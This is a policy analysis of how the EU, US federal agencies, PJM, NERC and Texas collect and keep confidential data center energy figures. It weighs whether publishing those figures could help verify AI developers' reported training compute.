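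### What EU data centers report each year

The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 created the EU's reporting duty, and the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 lists the data that operators must report. The duty applies to any data center whose installed computing equipment can draw at least 500 kilowatts (kW), except sites that serve only defence or civil protection. Operators report by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year, so the authorities may not learn how much electricity a site used in January until up to 16 months later.

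Each operator reports the site's name, owner, municipality, floor area and installed IT power. It separately reports the site's total energy use and the energy used by its computing equipment, along with water use, waste heat and renewable energy, including any covered by power purchase agreements. It also reports server capacity, storage capacity and data traffic. The list has no entry for AI chips and doesn't separate AI from other work.

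The Commission and the national authorities must keep the figures for individual sites confidential. The public sees totals for each country and for the EU, such as the number of reporting sites, their installed IT power and their energy use, plus averages of ratios like PUE. However, the directive requires operators to publish much of the same information, except business secrets.

An official with access to the database could calculate a site's PUE instead of assuming it. That would make the conversion from energy to compute only slightly more accurate, because PUE is one of the smaller sources of error and the official still wouldn't know which chips the site has or how much of the energy went to AI.

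The database is more useful for ruling out large runs. Under the most generous assumptions, a run of 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act's threshold, uses about 2.4 GWh. A site just below the reporting limit, drawing 550 kW with cooling, would need six months to use that much. Officials could therefore use the database to check nearly every EU site that could train such a model within a few months. But the AI Act also covers models sold in the EU that were trained elsewhere, and the database does not include sites outside the EU.

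National totals don't allow this check. A site that draws a steady 100 MW uses 0.88 TWh a year. If permits showed that one such site had opened in a country with few large data centers, an outsider could attribute much of a jump in the national total to it, but in a country with many, growth elsewhere would hide the new site's use. Even where an estimate was possible, it would cover only the site's total use, all of which could have gone to serving users.

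The Commission also proposed a rating scheme for data centers in 2026, but it does not require operators to state their total power use. A rating could help a customer choose an efficient data center, though an outsider would learn little from it about how much computing a site does, since a 5 MW site and a 500 MW site can have the same PUE.

### The AI Act's figure for one model

Annex XI of the AI Act lists the technical documents that a developer of a general-purpose model must keep. They must cover the model's "known or estimated energy consumption", the training time, and the computing resources used for training, for example the number of floating-point operations. The Commission's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, includes a form for these items, where developers record training energy in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures.

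Developers give these documents to the AI Office or a national authority on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in them. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter set of documents, which need not include the model's energy use. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

A regulator with the complete file doesn't need to infer compute from energy, because the developer reports both, but could still use the energy figure to check the compute figure. Suppose a developer declares 0.9×10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, and 40 GWh. Even on the least favourable conversion from the earlier section, 40 GWh corresponds to 2×10^25 FLOP, more than twice the declared amount, so an official would have reason to ask questions. The developer might have an innocent explanation, since 40 GWh would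 correspond to about 0.9×10^25 FLOP if the chips spent the whole run on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation.

This check works only if the energy figure comes from a meter. When a developer doesn't know its model's energy use, Annex XI lets it base the figure on the computing resources it used. The result would be like Meta's emissions figure for Llama 3.1, which was calculated from chip-hours and so can't be used to check them. A developer that rents its chips may well have to use this method, because the provider reads the meter. Neither the directive nor the AI Act links the data center database to the model documents, so an official can't count on having both to compare.

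### The American survey that a lawsuit stopped

The United States has no counterpart to the EU database. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics agency, runs ten electric power surveys that collect data from those who produce, transmit, deliver and sell electricity (EIA, 2025). Data centers buy electricity, so they normally don't file.

In 2024 EIA used emergency authority to survey one kind of data center, cryptocurrency mines. It stopped after mining interests sued and called the survey rushed and invasive, according to Reuters' *US will roll out pilot surveys to track energy use by data centers*. In the settlement, EIA agreed to destroy the responses it had received and to follow the usual public comment process for any new survey.

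On 25 March 2026, EIA launched three voluntary pilot studies (EIA, 2026). It used web forms in Texas and Washington state and in-person interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It asked each of the 196 companies it had identified as running data centers in these areas to report on at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, server metrics and cooling. Tristan Abbey, EIA's administrator, told Reuters that the pilots were "a data exploration exercise" and that a regular survey would follow.

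A voluntary sample like this can test whether operators understand the questions, but it can't give a reliable total. Companies choose whether to answer, and a company with a dozen sites could satisfy the request by reporting only on its least revealing site.

Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to EIA the same day to ask for a mandatory annual survey that would collect hourly data and separate AI from other computing. In the letter, which Warren's office published, they argue that EIA already has the legal power to do this. The Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974 lets the agency demand data from facilities engaged in "major energy consumption."

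In its reply of 9 April, EIA (2026) said the pilots had to be voluntary because they ran under a general clearance from the White House budget office, which approves federal surveys. It planned a second round in at least three more states, with questions on annual electricity use, on-site generation and the type of data center. It also planned to develop a mandatory survey, with the public notice and comment it had skipped in 2024. *Energy Information Administration announces plans for a mandatory data center survey* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, presented the reply as a first and as a way to hold technology companies to their promise to pay a fair share of utility costs.

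### Form EIA-872

EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) summarises the notice in the Federal Register. Form EIA-872 would go to every American data center designed for at least 1 MW of IT power. EIA expects 1,400 respondents to file once a year and spend 12,200 hours in total, or almost nine hours each. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. EIA would then run the survey in 2027 and ask about 2026.

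The notice mentions energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics" but doesn't list the questions. It also doesn't say whether a reply is mandatory, although EIA had told Warren in April that it was planning a mandatory survey. The White House budget office still has to approve the form.

EIA's definition of a facility covers a separate building or clearly defined area for computing equipment, plus the backup power and cooling that support it, according to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news site JD Supra. The definition also covers a campus whose buildings share power and cooling. If such a campus files one form, it could report the energy use of its AI halls and ordinary cloud buildings as a single figure.

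The survey's 1 MW limit is low enough to include any single site that could complete, within a year, a training run above the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A site at the limit with a PUE of 1.1 uses at most 9.6 GWh a year, while a run of 10^26 FLOP needs 24 GWh even under the most generous assumptions. Because the limit refers to design capacity, the survey would also include a new building that is half empty.

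EIA would publish the results only as aggregates, under the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 (CIPSEA). An agency that collects data under the act's confidentiality pledge may use them only for statistical purposes. EIA may not release a company's answers without consent, even in response to a freedom-of-information request, and nobody may use them to regulate or prosecute that company. An official who deliberately discloses them risks up to five years in prison and a fine of $250,000. EIA has long given survey respondents a pledge on these terms, and its *CIPSEA Confidentiality Pledge Revision Notice* (2017) changed the wording.

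These terms keep the data from other parts of government as well as the public. A state attorney general who suspected a developer of under-reporting its training compute could not get the developer's Form EIA-872 to check. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission holds the site data and also enforces the AI Act, even if no rule connects the two roles.

Researchers could get limited access to EIA's confidential data. The agency's *Agency Information Collection Request for Comments* seeks approval from the White House budget office for security requirements for people who want that access, but it doesn't mention data centers. If EIA gave researchers access to the new survey's data on such terms, they could compare site records with satellite estimates like Epoch AI's and publish the average size of the errors, but not the record for any one site.

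EIA publishes the output of individual power plants by name, including plants owned by private companies. The public can look up how much the Clinton nuclear plant in Illinois generated last year, but under the proposed terms a data center's electricity use would not be public. A data center that runs its own gas turbines might still appear in the power plant files if the turbines total at least 1 MW and are connected to the grid.

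EIA's published totals would help settle some disputes among the estimates in an earlier section. The Harvard-led team put 403 large sites at 82 TWh, and the Berkeley researchers put all American data centers at 192 TWh for 2024. EIA's figure would cover a later year, so analysts would have to allow for growth. It would not show how much electricity went to AI unless the form includes that question, and a total for 1,400 sites cannot show the size of one training run.

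### Utilities' sales figures

Utilities also report their annual sales to the federal government on Form EIA-861, and EIA publishes the results for each utility. Grist's *Where Data Center Electricity Use Is Soaring Highest* points out that such surveys usually sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, so the data don't separate data centers from offices and factories.

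The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill on infrastructure permits, would direct EIA to measure data center electricity use. In November, Grist described the bill as under consideration in the Senate. 商傳媒 reported on 4 December that Congress had passed it on 1 December, and that it requires EIA to change Form EIA-861 to include computing sites in its regular statistics. This second-hand report is the only source for the bill's passage, and it mentions neither the president's signature nor a date for the new form.

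If EIA added a data center category and kept publishing the form utility by utility, outsiders would learn more than they would from Form EIA-872. For a utility with a single large data center customer, the published total would reveal that customer's annual use almost exactly. Entergy Louisiana is a likely example. Its public filings black out the load of Meta's Hyperion campus, but once the campus opens, it could easily account for most of the electricity Entergy sells to data centers in the state. The annual total would then show how much of its contracted power Meta uses, which outsiders cannot learn from the gas plant applications.

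EIA could prevent this by withholding figures that would identify one customer, as statistical agencies commonly do. The categories also would not show what the electricity was used for. An annual sales figure for Hyperion would combine training, experiments, inference and cooling, and would leave out any power that Meta generated on site.

### Registries of the largest loads

Grid operators need data to know which customers could strain the grid, and by how much. PJM, which covers 13 states and Washington, DC, had no queue or register for large customers and relied on forecasts from utilities. PJM (2026) reported that 12 of these utilities presented proposals for large loads on 29 September, mostly for data centers.

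PJM started a large load registry on 12 October 2026. Utilities must report customers that use large amounts of electricity at a single site, such as a data center or factory (Fox 32 Chicago, *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*). The registry was part of a larger plan, most of which FERC, the federal energy regulator, rejected on 9 October. The rejected parts included rules that would have let PJM cut off new large customers first in a shortage. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC found those rules intruded on the states' powers.

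The size limit is 50 MW at one location. PJM used that definition in a new proposal to FERC on 16 November. Under the proposal, the registry would set a baseline for each customer's current service, and PJM would study any request for more. PJM asked for the related new services to start on 16 March 2027, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

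PJM's area includes Northern Virginia, Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio and Amazon's sites in Pennsylvania, so the registry should include many of the country's largest AI data centers. Under the earlier example's assumptions, a 50 MW site with H100s would take about 100 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. Under the most generous assumptions, a 10 MW site could do the same work in the same time, but the registry would not include it. The registry also has no category for AI, so it would list a 50 MW steel mill alongside a training cluster.

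The registry lists the largest customers but doesn't appear to record their hourly power use. Its contents go to PJM, and neither Fox 32 Chicago nor The Vanguard USA describes a public version. Utilities sometimes publish their own totals, as Dominion Energy did in its letter to PJM.

On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules, to act on "computational loads", meaning the power demand of servers, storage and networking equipment. According to National Law Review's *FERC Directs NERC To File Reliability Standards That Apply To Data Centers* (2026), NERC had until 31 December 2026 to file new standards and a rule requiring operators of such loads to register, and until 1 March 2027 to file a plan for further standards. Registration may lead to a national list of these operators. NERC and PJM each submitted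 proposals in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026). 商傳媒 reports that NERC's standards cover loads of at least 50 MW supplied at more than 100 kilovolts.

NERC publishes the names of the power companies on its existing register. If it does the same for data center operators, outsiders would get an official list of companies with very large computing loads, but not necessarily the locations of their sites or how much electricity they use.

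The standards could eventually produce more revealing records than the list. NERC is worried about rapid changes in data centers' demand, including large drops and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", according to POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*. Some of those oscillations probably come from the training cycles described in the previous section. Engineers need many readings a second to study them. Instruments on the transmission grid already take at least 30 a second, while the simulated detector needed only two.

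Such a record, made beside an AI data center, might show when a large training job was running. It would belong to a grid operator or utility that wants to prevent blackouts, and energy regulators usually keep detailed data about critical equipment from the public. In its order, FERC asks NERC to address the risk to the grid but does not assign anyone to identify workloads. A state that wanted to verify an AI agreement might still find it easier to build on these instruments than to install its own.

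### The Texas audit

Texas has collected more information from individual data centers than any federal survey so far. Earlier in 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers' water and energy use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, sent the developers of over 400 data center projects more than 250 questions, which also covered tax breaks, effects on nearby communities and the resources each project would need. KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that 95% of the projects replied.

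ERCOT had promised to keep individual answers confidential and publish only a combined report. It then asked developers for permission to publish each project's energy use, water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. By the morning of 3 December, six projects had agreed. Chad Seely, an ERCOT senior vice president, thought some developers were reluctant to give exact locations, so ERCOT will now name only the county. He refused further exceptions because he didn't want each data center to pick which items it will release.

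ERCOT expected to finish the audit by 10 December and to present its findings on 17 December to the Public Utility Commission of Texas, the state's power regulator. It will release the volunteers' answers in January. The state won't list the projects that declined, so readers will have to use other sources to identify them.

Six out of more than 400 is about 1.5%, and those six are unlikely to be typical, because a developer with a secret tenant or a large AI cluster has more reason to refuse than one with a small commercial site. The audit also includes projects that don't yet operate, so some of its energy figures will be demand forecasts, which have the same weaknesses as the gigawatt capacities that companies announce.

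Giving a site's county instead of its coordinates may protect large sites less than their owners hope, since the county was enough for Epoch AI to find Amazon's buildings in Mississippi. If analysts found a Texas site this way, they could use its energy figure to work out how much of its capacity the operator uses. Small sites are harder to spot, so giving only the county would protect them better.

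State politics may change the terms. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium on data centers, and legislators have already filed several bills to restrict them. Courtney Hjaltman, a member of the utility commission, urged developers to publish their answers before the legislature meets to show that they are good neighbours.

### Proposals to separate AI, and training, from other use

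None of the data collected so far separates training from other work, though some proposals would. In *Information is Power* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asks Congress to make EIA set up a mandatory reporting framework. Operators would report separate figures for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery, and would divide AI work into training and inference. ARI argues that researchers have had to reconstruct consumption from poor data, and cites estimates of the energy per chatbot query that range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

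Reporting AI electricity use separately, as the senators requested, would remove a large error at mixed sites, where most of the electricity may go to other work. With the hourly data they also requested, a site's busiest hour of the year would give a firmer minimum for its capacity than its average load does, and a step up in load would show when a new hall opened.

A separate figure for training would help most at large sites that mainly serve users. The earlier test rules out a training run above 10^26 FLOP if a site's total energy use is below 24 GWh, but no large AI site uses that little. If the 100 MW site in the example reported that only 20 of its 240 GWh went to training, that would rule out such a run, even though the site has ample capacity for one. If it reported 120 GWh for training, one model could have used up to about 5×10^26 FLOP, so a run above 10^26 FLOP could not be ruled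 out.

The company that reports a data center's energy use may not know what the computing was for. A building's owner may rent halls to a cloud company, which rents chips to a developer, and the owner knows only how much power the tenant's equipment draws. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so the company that meters the power for their runs usually doesn't know the workload. A rule would have to require the developer to pass along the split between training and other work, or accept an estimate.

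Operators would also need a definition of training, because without one, two companies that did identical work could report different splits between training and inference. During reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time on the same kind of work they do when users query a model. The EU counts generating private synthetic data towards a model's training compute, although an operator could reasonably record it as inference.

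Annual reporting creates one more gap. A run that starts in November and ends in February falls into two reporting years. If it used 40 GWh, half in each year, the site could report 20 GWh of training each year and stay under the 24 GWh threshold both times. To catch this, an outsider would have to wait for the second year's figures and add the two years together.

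## Should data centers' energy use be made public?

Officials do not publish most of the site-level energy figures they collect. Several arguments for publishing them support only requiring operators to report them to officials, which is a separate question. The EU has had the fullest dispute over publication so far.

### How the EU came to keep site figures confidential

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data center operators to publish information about their sites' energy performance, except what trade-secret or confidentiality law protects. In December 2023 the Commission circulated a draft of the detailed rules, under which its new database would show the public only totals for each country and for the EU. The draft did not specify how officials should handle a request from a journalist or a rival company for one site's figures.

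On 15 January 2024 the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE (2024) proposed a paragraph that would oblige the Commission and national governments to keep all the reported information confidential, even when someone requested it under the EU's laws on access to official documents and environmental information. The group's members include Amazon, Google and Meta. It explained that the Commission might otherwise have to release the data after requests from "competitors and NGOs". It also wanted officials to erase each site's data within two years.

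Schmidt and Joyner (2026) reported in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an investigation for the journalism group Investigate Europe, that Microsoft had proposed an identical article. They found that the Commission added it almost word for word to the final rules of March 2024. Article 5 now treats all information about individual data centers as confidential on the grounds that it affects their operators' commercial interests.

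The European Commission gave its reasons for requiring that individual sites' figures stay confidential in a recital that also closely follows DIGITALEUROPE's draft. It noted that the directive bars publication of information protected by trade-secret law and that the database should be public in aggregated form. The requirement doesn't follow from these points, because trade-secret law may protect only some of a site's figures, and a duty to publish totals doesn't require officials to refuse requests for the rest.

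In early 2025 a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that the clause also applied to them. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, written with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the German trade association Bitkom have since cited the EU rules when lobbying for similar secrecy in Germany.

### The Aarhus objection and the replies

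Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the confidentiality clause could violate the Aarhus Convention, an international treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, said he couldn't recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation.

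Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam objected to the "sweeping presumption of confidentiality" and said officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. The objection is strongest on this point. The convention lets authorities withhold commercially confidential information, but they must first consider the public interest in disclosure, and a blanket rule skips that step. The convention also gives extra weight to disclosing information about emissions. It is less clear how much this helps the case for disclosure, because a data center's electricity use is not itself an emission, although its diesel generators do emit.

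The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An EU official, speaking anonymously, added that staff had followed their usual practice of analysing the feedback and adopting a text that reflected it. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency "while protecting confidential business information". DIGITALEUROPE didn't respond.

The Commission's answer is partly right. Its draft did limit what the Commission itself would publish, but DIGITALEUROPE asked for the extra paragraph because it feared that the draft still allowed people to request access to the data. The clause the Commission added stopped people from getting the data that way.

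According to sources close to the matter, the Commission also worries that operators would stop reporting if it published their figures. Yet even with the figures kept secret, only 36% of eligible data centers, about 770, have reported by the EU's count, and the Commission considers only 80% of the reported data reliable. The Texas audit gives the worry some support. After the grid operator promised confidentiality, 95% of projects replied, but only six had agreed to publication by early December. Neither case shows how many operators would have reported had they known their answers would be public.

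Operators still have their own duty to publish under the directive. Hale (2026), in *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*, reported in October that most data centers still refused to disclose their water and electricity use.

The confidentiality clause has survived a revision. In May, Pacheco's *MEPs accuse EU of copy-pasting Microsoft lobbying into data centre law* (2026) reported that 35 members of the European Parliament had asked the Commission to delete it, arguing that it went far beyond protecting legitimate trade secrets. On 21 September the Commission announced its sustainability label for data centers. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the public will see a site's grades for energy and water efficiency, some details of its energy supply, and whether it offers services to the grid and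 is ready to supply waste heat for reuse. Site-specific information that isn't on the label will remain confidential. Parliament and the Council had two months to object but could not amend the text.

A week later the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint with the Aarhus Convention's compliance committee. Its *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) says officials hold the key figures for AI data centers across Europe and won't let the public see them. The committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible, according to Dnews' *Η Κομισιόν κατηγορείται ότι αποκρύπτει τις περιβαλλοντικές επιπτώσεις των data centers*, a Greek news report. If it accepts the case, it could find the EU in breach of the convention.

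### Arguments for publication

Households and data centers pay for the same power plants and lines, so households have an interest in how utilities divide the costs. Members of the European Parliament blamed the rapid construction of data centers for rising electricity prices, though they didn't estimate the effect. In Louisiana, Entergy customers can't use the public case file to compare Meta's share of demand with its share of the costs, because the file leaves out Meta's load.

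Utilities could reply that the state commission sees the undisclosed numbers and sets the rates, but that protects customers only as far as they trust the commission. Customers who want to check whether a data center pays its share need its peak demand and contract terms more than its annual energy use, because utilities build plants and lines to meet peak demand.

**Grid planning.** ARI argues that without data from individual sites, grid operators make cautious, costly assumptions that can raise consumers' bills. It describes a voltage fluctuation in Virginia that made 60 data centers switch to their own generators at once, forcing operators to urgently cut power plants' output. Large companies can also move computing between sites when prices change, and planners who can't see these shifts have to keep more plants in reserve.

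This argument strongly supports reporting energy use but only weakly supports publishing it, since planners can use confidential data just as well. ARI itself suggests that EIA could anonymise and aggregate the figures before releasing them. The second-by-second data that grid engineers need would also reveal the most about AI training, which is another reason to limit who sees them.

AlgorithmWatch argues that publishing figures for individual sites would let people document local environmental effects and test companies' green claims. The Sustainable Digital Infrastructure Alliance (SDIA) also asked the Commission to release detailed environmental data so that civil society could study it.

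DIGITALEUROPE (2025) replies that a site's total energy use mostly reflects its size. Two sites with the same PUE can have very different totals, so the total doesn't show which is better run. That is true, but the nearby grid has to supply the total, however efficient the site is. Readers can use PUE to compare how much energy operators waste, but they need the total to know what a new campus will do to the region. The EU's label will provide PUE but not the total.

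Regulators depend on AI developers' own reports of training compute. Utility meter readings could provide a check on false reports, because developers don't own the meters. This check is weak for large developers, because a site's total energy use doesn't show how much went to a single training run. It works mainly for ruling out large runs at small sites.

Few of the people campaigning for publication make this argument. AlgorithmWatch and the members of Parliament write about climate, prices and local grids. ARI does want separate figures for training, but to help with grid planning and energy efficiency.

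### Security, cost and misleading comparisons

In its 2024 submission, DIGITALEUROPE warned that figures for energy use and data traffic could show attackers which sites are strategically important. Publishing these figures adds little risk for the largest AI campuses, because analysts can already work out their size and location from satellite images and permits. The risk is more serious for a medium-sized site in an unmarked building, which outsiders might otherwise overlook. Publishing the site's county instead of its address, or a size range instead of an exact figure, would reduce that risk. The new EU rules also no longer require data centers to report data traffic.

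Publishing a site's annual electricity use takes an operator almost no extra work once it has reported the figure, and the EU's database will generate the labels automatically. Reporting takes more work, and EIA expects its proposed survey to take each respondent nearly nine hours a year. The burden is heavier for colocation companies, which rent space to tenants who run their own servers. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that these companies have to collect data from their tenants, whose contracts may restrict what they can share. That objection applies to details of the equipment inside the halls, though, because the company already gets an electricity bill for the whole building.

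The industry also complains that published figures invite unfair comparisons. DIGITALEUROPE argues that a large site in a warm country could look worse than a less efficient one in a cool country. It adds that operators might build more and smaller sites, which are often less efficient, to keep their published figures down. There is little sign of this so far. Meta publishes annual electricity use for each data center it owns, and is planning a multi-gigawatt campus in Louisiana.

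Ratios such as PUE can mislead too, because cooling takes more energy in a hot climate. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's *Comments on the Draft EU Data Centre Sustainability Rating Scheme* (2026) asked the Commission to correct the grades for climate. Peters (2026), in *EU’s First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*, makes a similar complaint for a technology trade association. The Commission chose to attach to each label a document explaining how climate affects PUE.

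Operators have reason to care about the grades. In its summary *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), the law firm Linklaters expects the labels to affect access to green finance and public contracts. But these complaints about how the Commission grades sites aren't reasons to hide a site's electricity use.

Published totals could also mislead people about AI. A reader might convert a site's total annual energy use into FLOP and report the result as one model's training compute, which could be wrong by a factor of twenty or more. But secrecy doesn't prevent such errors. Luccioni and colleagues found that people already repeat rough estimates as facts when they have nothing better.

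### Is a site's electricity use a trade secret?

EU law defines a trade secret as information that people in the field don't generally know and can't readily obtain, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. In its 2025 paper, DIGITALEUROPE argues that total energy use is sensitive because competitors could deduce a site's computing capacity and customer base from it. To justify keeping the figure from the public because of a company's AI work, the argument needs four premises:

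1. A site's energy use shows its computing capacity.
2. Its capacity shows the company's AI plans.
3. Rivals can't already learn this.
4. The harm to the company outweighs the public's interest.

**Published energy use can help a rival estimate a data center's capacity.** For example, a rival might have used images to estimate the capacity of the 147 MW Abilene building discussed earlier to within a factor of 1.4, or between 105 and 206 MW. If the operator published a year's energy use of 0.9 TWh, the average draw would be 103 MW. AI training sites typically draw 62 to 75% of their capacity, so the rival could narrow the range to between 137 and 166 MW. The rival would need to know that the site was busy, since a half-empty large building can use as much electricity as a full small one, and would still have to guess which chips the building holds.

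DIGITALEUROPE gave a stronger example in 2024, warning that a rival could work out an operator's hardware and services from the number of server racks, and that the risk grows when officials release all the indicators together. This seems right, because floor area and IT energy together would show how much power a hall uses per square metre, which helps to distinguish an AI hall from an ordinary one. That is a reason to withhold some of the indicators, but not necessarily the energy total.

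A company's data center capacity shows little about its AI plans. Even an exact annual energy total for a site can leave the size of any one training run uncertain by a factor of more than 100. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's capacity was growing fast. Annual totals also describe past energy use, while companies often announce the gigawatts they plan years ahead.

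If a data center's yearly energy total is too vague to expose a developer's false report, it is also too vague to show a rival the size of the developer's next model. Disclosure is most likely to reveal a model's size when the site has one tenant and was built for one run, especially if the readings are frequent enough to show when the run began.

The claim about customers is more convincing. If a colocation company has one large tenant, a sudden fall in its electricity use could tell competitors that the tenant has left. But competitors might misread the fall, since electricity use at Meta's New Albany site fell by a third the year before the company announced a huge AI cluster there.

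**Rivals can already learn a good deal about the large sites from the outside estimates and the companies' own figures.** Microsoft's 2026 fact sheet, published three months after its reply to Investigate Europe, gave annual electricity use for 29 locations, including Madrid and Vienna. Meta publishes the figure for its site in Luleå, Sweden. The EU clause treats the same kind of figure as confidential when the operator reports it to the database. Microsoft's figures may combine several buildings, and they leave out those it rents, so they don't exactly match what the database collects. Still, it is hard to argue that annual totals are always secret when two of the largest operators publish theirs.

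The premise does hold for small sites, rented halls and buildings whose cooling equipment isn't visible from above. It also holds for how heavily a company uses its machines, which satellite images can't show. If the 147 MW building used only 0.5 TWh in a year, competitors could conclude that demand was weak, and customers could press for lower prices. For a large site, this usage rate is probably the most valuable secret in the energy figure, but it reveals little about any training run.

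The balance between the harm of disclosure and the public interest differs from site to site. None of the submissions puts a figure on the harm. Microsoft and Meta seem to find the harm tolerable when totals are at least several months old, but they chose to publish and decided what to include. A single figure reveals more about the business of a company with one building than of a company with thirty. The public's interest also grows with size, since a 300 MW campus affects a regional grid far more than a 600 kW server hall does.

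The argument for confidentiality is weakest for large AI campuses and strongest for small colocation sites. It supports exceptions for particular sites or indicators, which is close to Irion's case-by-case test, but not a rule that makes every site's figures confidential.

### Which design would inform whom about training?

Governments can choose between several forms of disclosure, and these differ in who learns something about training.

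| Design | What the public would learn about training | What a regulator would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National totals | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Hide every site |
| Yearly site totals, published promptly | Which sites couldn't have hosted a large run | The same | Reveal how busy each site is |
| Yearly site totals, published after a delay | The same, but later | The same, but later | Too late to act on before a model's release |
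| Confidential site reports | Nothing | A rough check on developers' reports | Depends on the regulator's willingness and legal power to use them |
| Energy divided into training and inference | The national share that goes to training | A much lower ceiling for one run, if it sees site data | Needs a definition of training and tenants' cooperation |
| Direct reports of training compute | The figure itself, if published | The figure itself | Rests on the developer's word |

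National totals are the easiest to defend on trade-secret grounds and the least useful. The Commission's total for 2025 was 20.7 TWh, according to Dnews. At the standard conversion, that would be enough for 1.7×10^28 FLOP, about 1,700 times the AI Act's threshold. InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure of 68 TWh for data centers in the EU in 2024. The Commission's total is less than a third of that, so it is incomplete and isn't a safe upper limit on AI computing in the EU. It rose 26% in a year, but part of the increase may come from more operators filing reports.

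**Delayed release** would weaken the trade-secret objection. After two years, a site's electricity figures would reveal little about its current customers, and most developers will have replaced the models they trained there. The delay would somewhat hinder researchers who study growth in capacity, though they already get Microsoft's voluntary figures up to two years late. A regulator couldn't use late figures to trigger the duties that apply when a model crosses a threshold, but could still use them to expose a false report, which might deter developers from making one. DIGITALEUROPE's 2024 proposal to erase the data within two years would have made such a delayed release impossible.

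**Confidential reporting to a regulator** works better than publication for checking developers, because an official can combine site figures with information the public will never see, such as which chips a site has and who rents them. But the public would have to trust the regulator to make the comparison, and campaigners in Europe have less reason for that trust since the Commission adopted the industry's wording. Confidential reporting also doesn't help people who want to know how a nearby data center affects their grid.

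ARI proposes a mandatory federal survey that would, among other things, divide AI energy use into training and inference. Voluntary disclosure hasn't produced such figures. ARI cites a 2024 study of 13 major AI data center operators in which only Google had revealed how much electricity its AI hardware used. If the national split were published, analysts would no longer have to extrapolate from one company's accounts.

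Figures for individual sites would be much more informative, because they could rule out a large training run even at a big site. But EIA's usual confidentiality terms would keep them from the public and from anyone enforcing a law.

**Direct reporting of training compute** avoids the conversion from energy. The AI Act already requires developers to document their training compute and give the figure to regulators on request. If developers published it, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, the public would learn more about a model's training than from any energy figure. Rivals would also learn more, so a developer has a better trade-secret argument against publishing its training compute than against publishing a site's electricity use.

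The weakness of direct reporting is that the developer supplies the number. An official could partly make up for this by comparing the declared compute with a meter reading from a landlord or utility, as they could with the energy figure in the AI Act's model documents. If the two did not match, the official would still need the developer's job records to resolve the discrepancy.

The Commission could make this comparison for sites in the EU without publishing either figure, if legislators clearly authorized it to use the data center database for that purpose. In the United States, where most of the largest known AI sites are, EIA's confidentiality terms would prevent the comparison.
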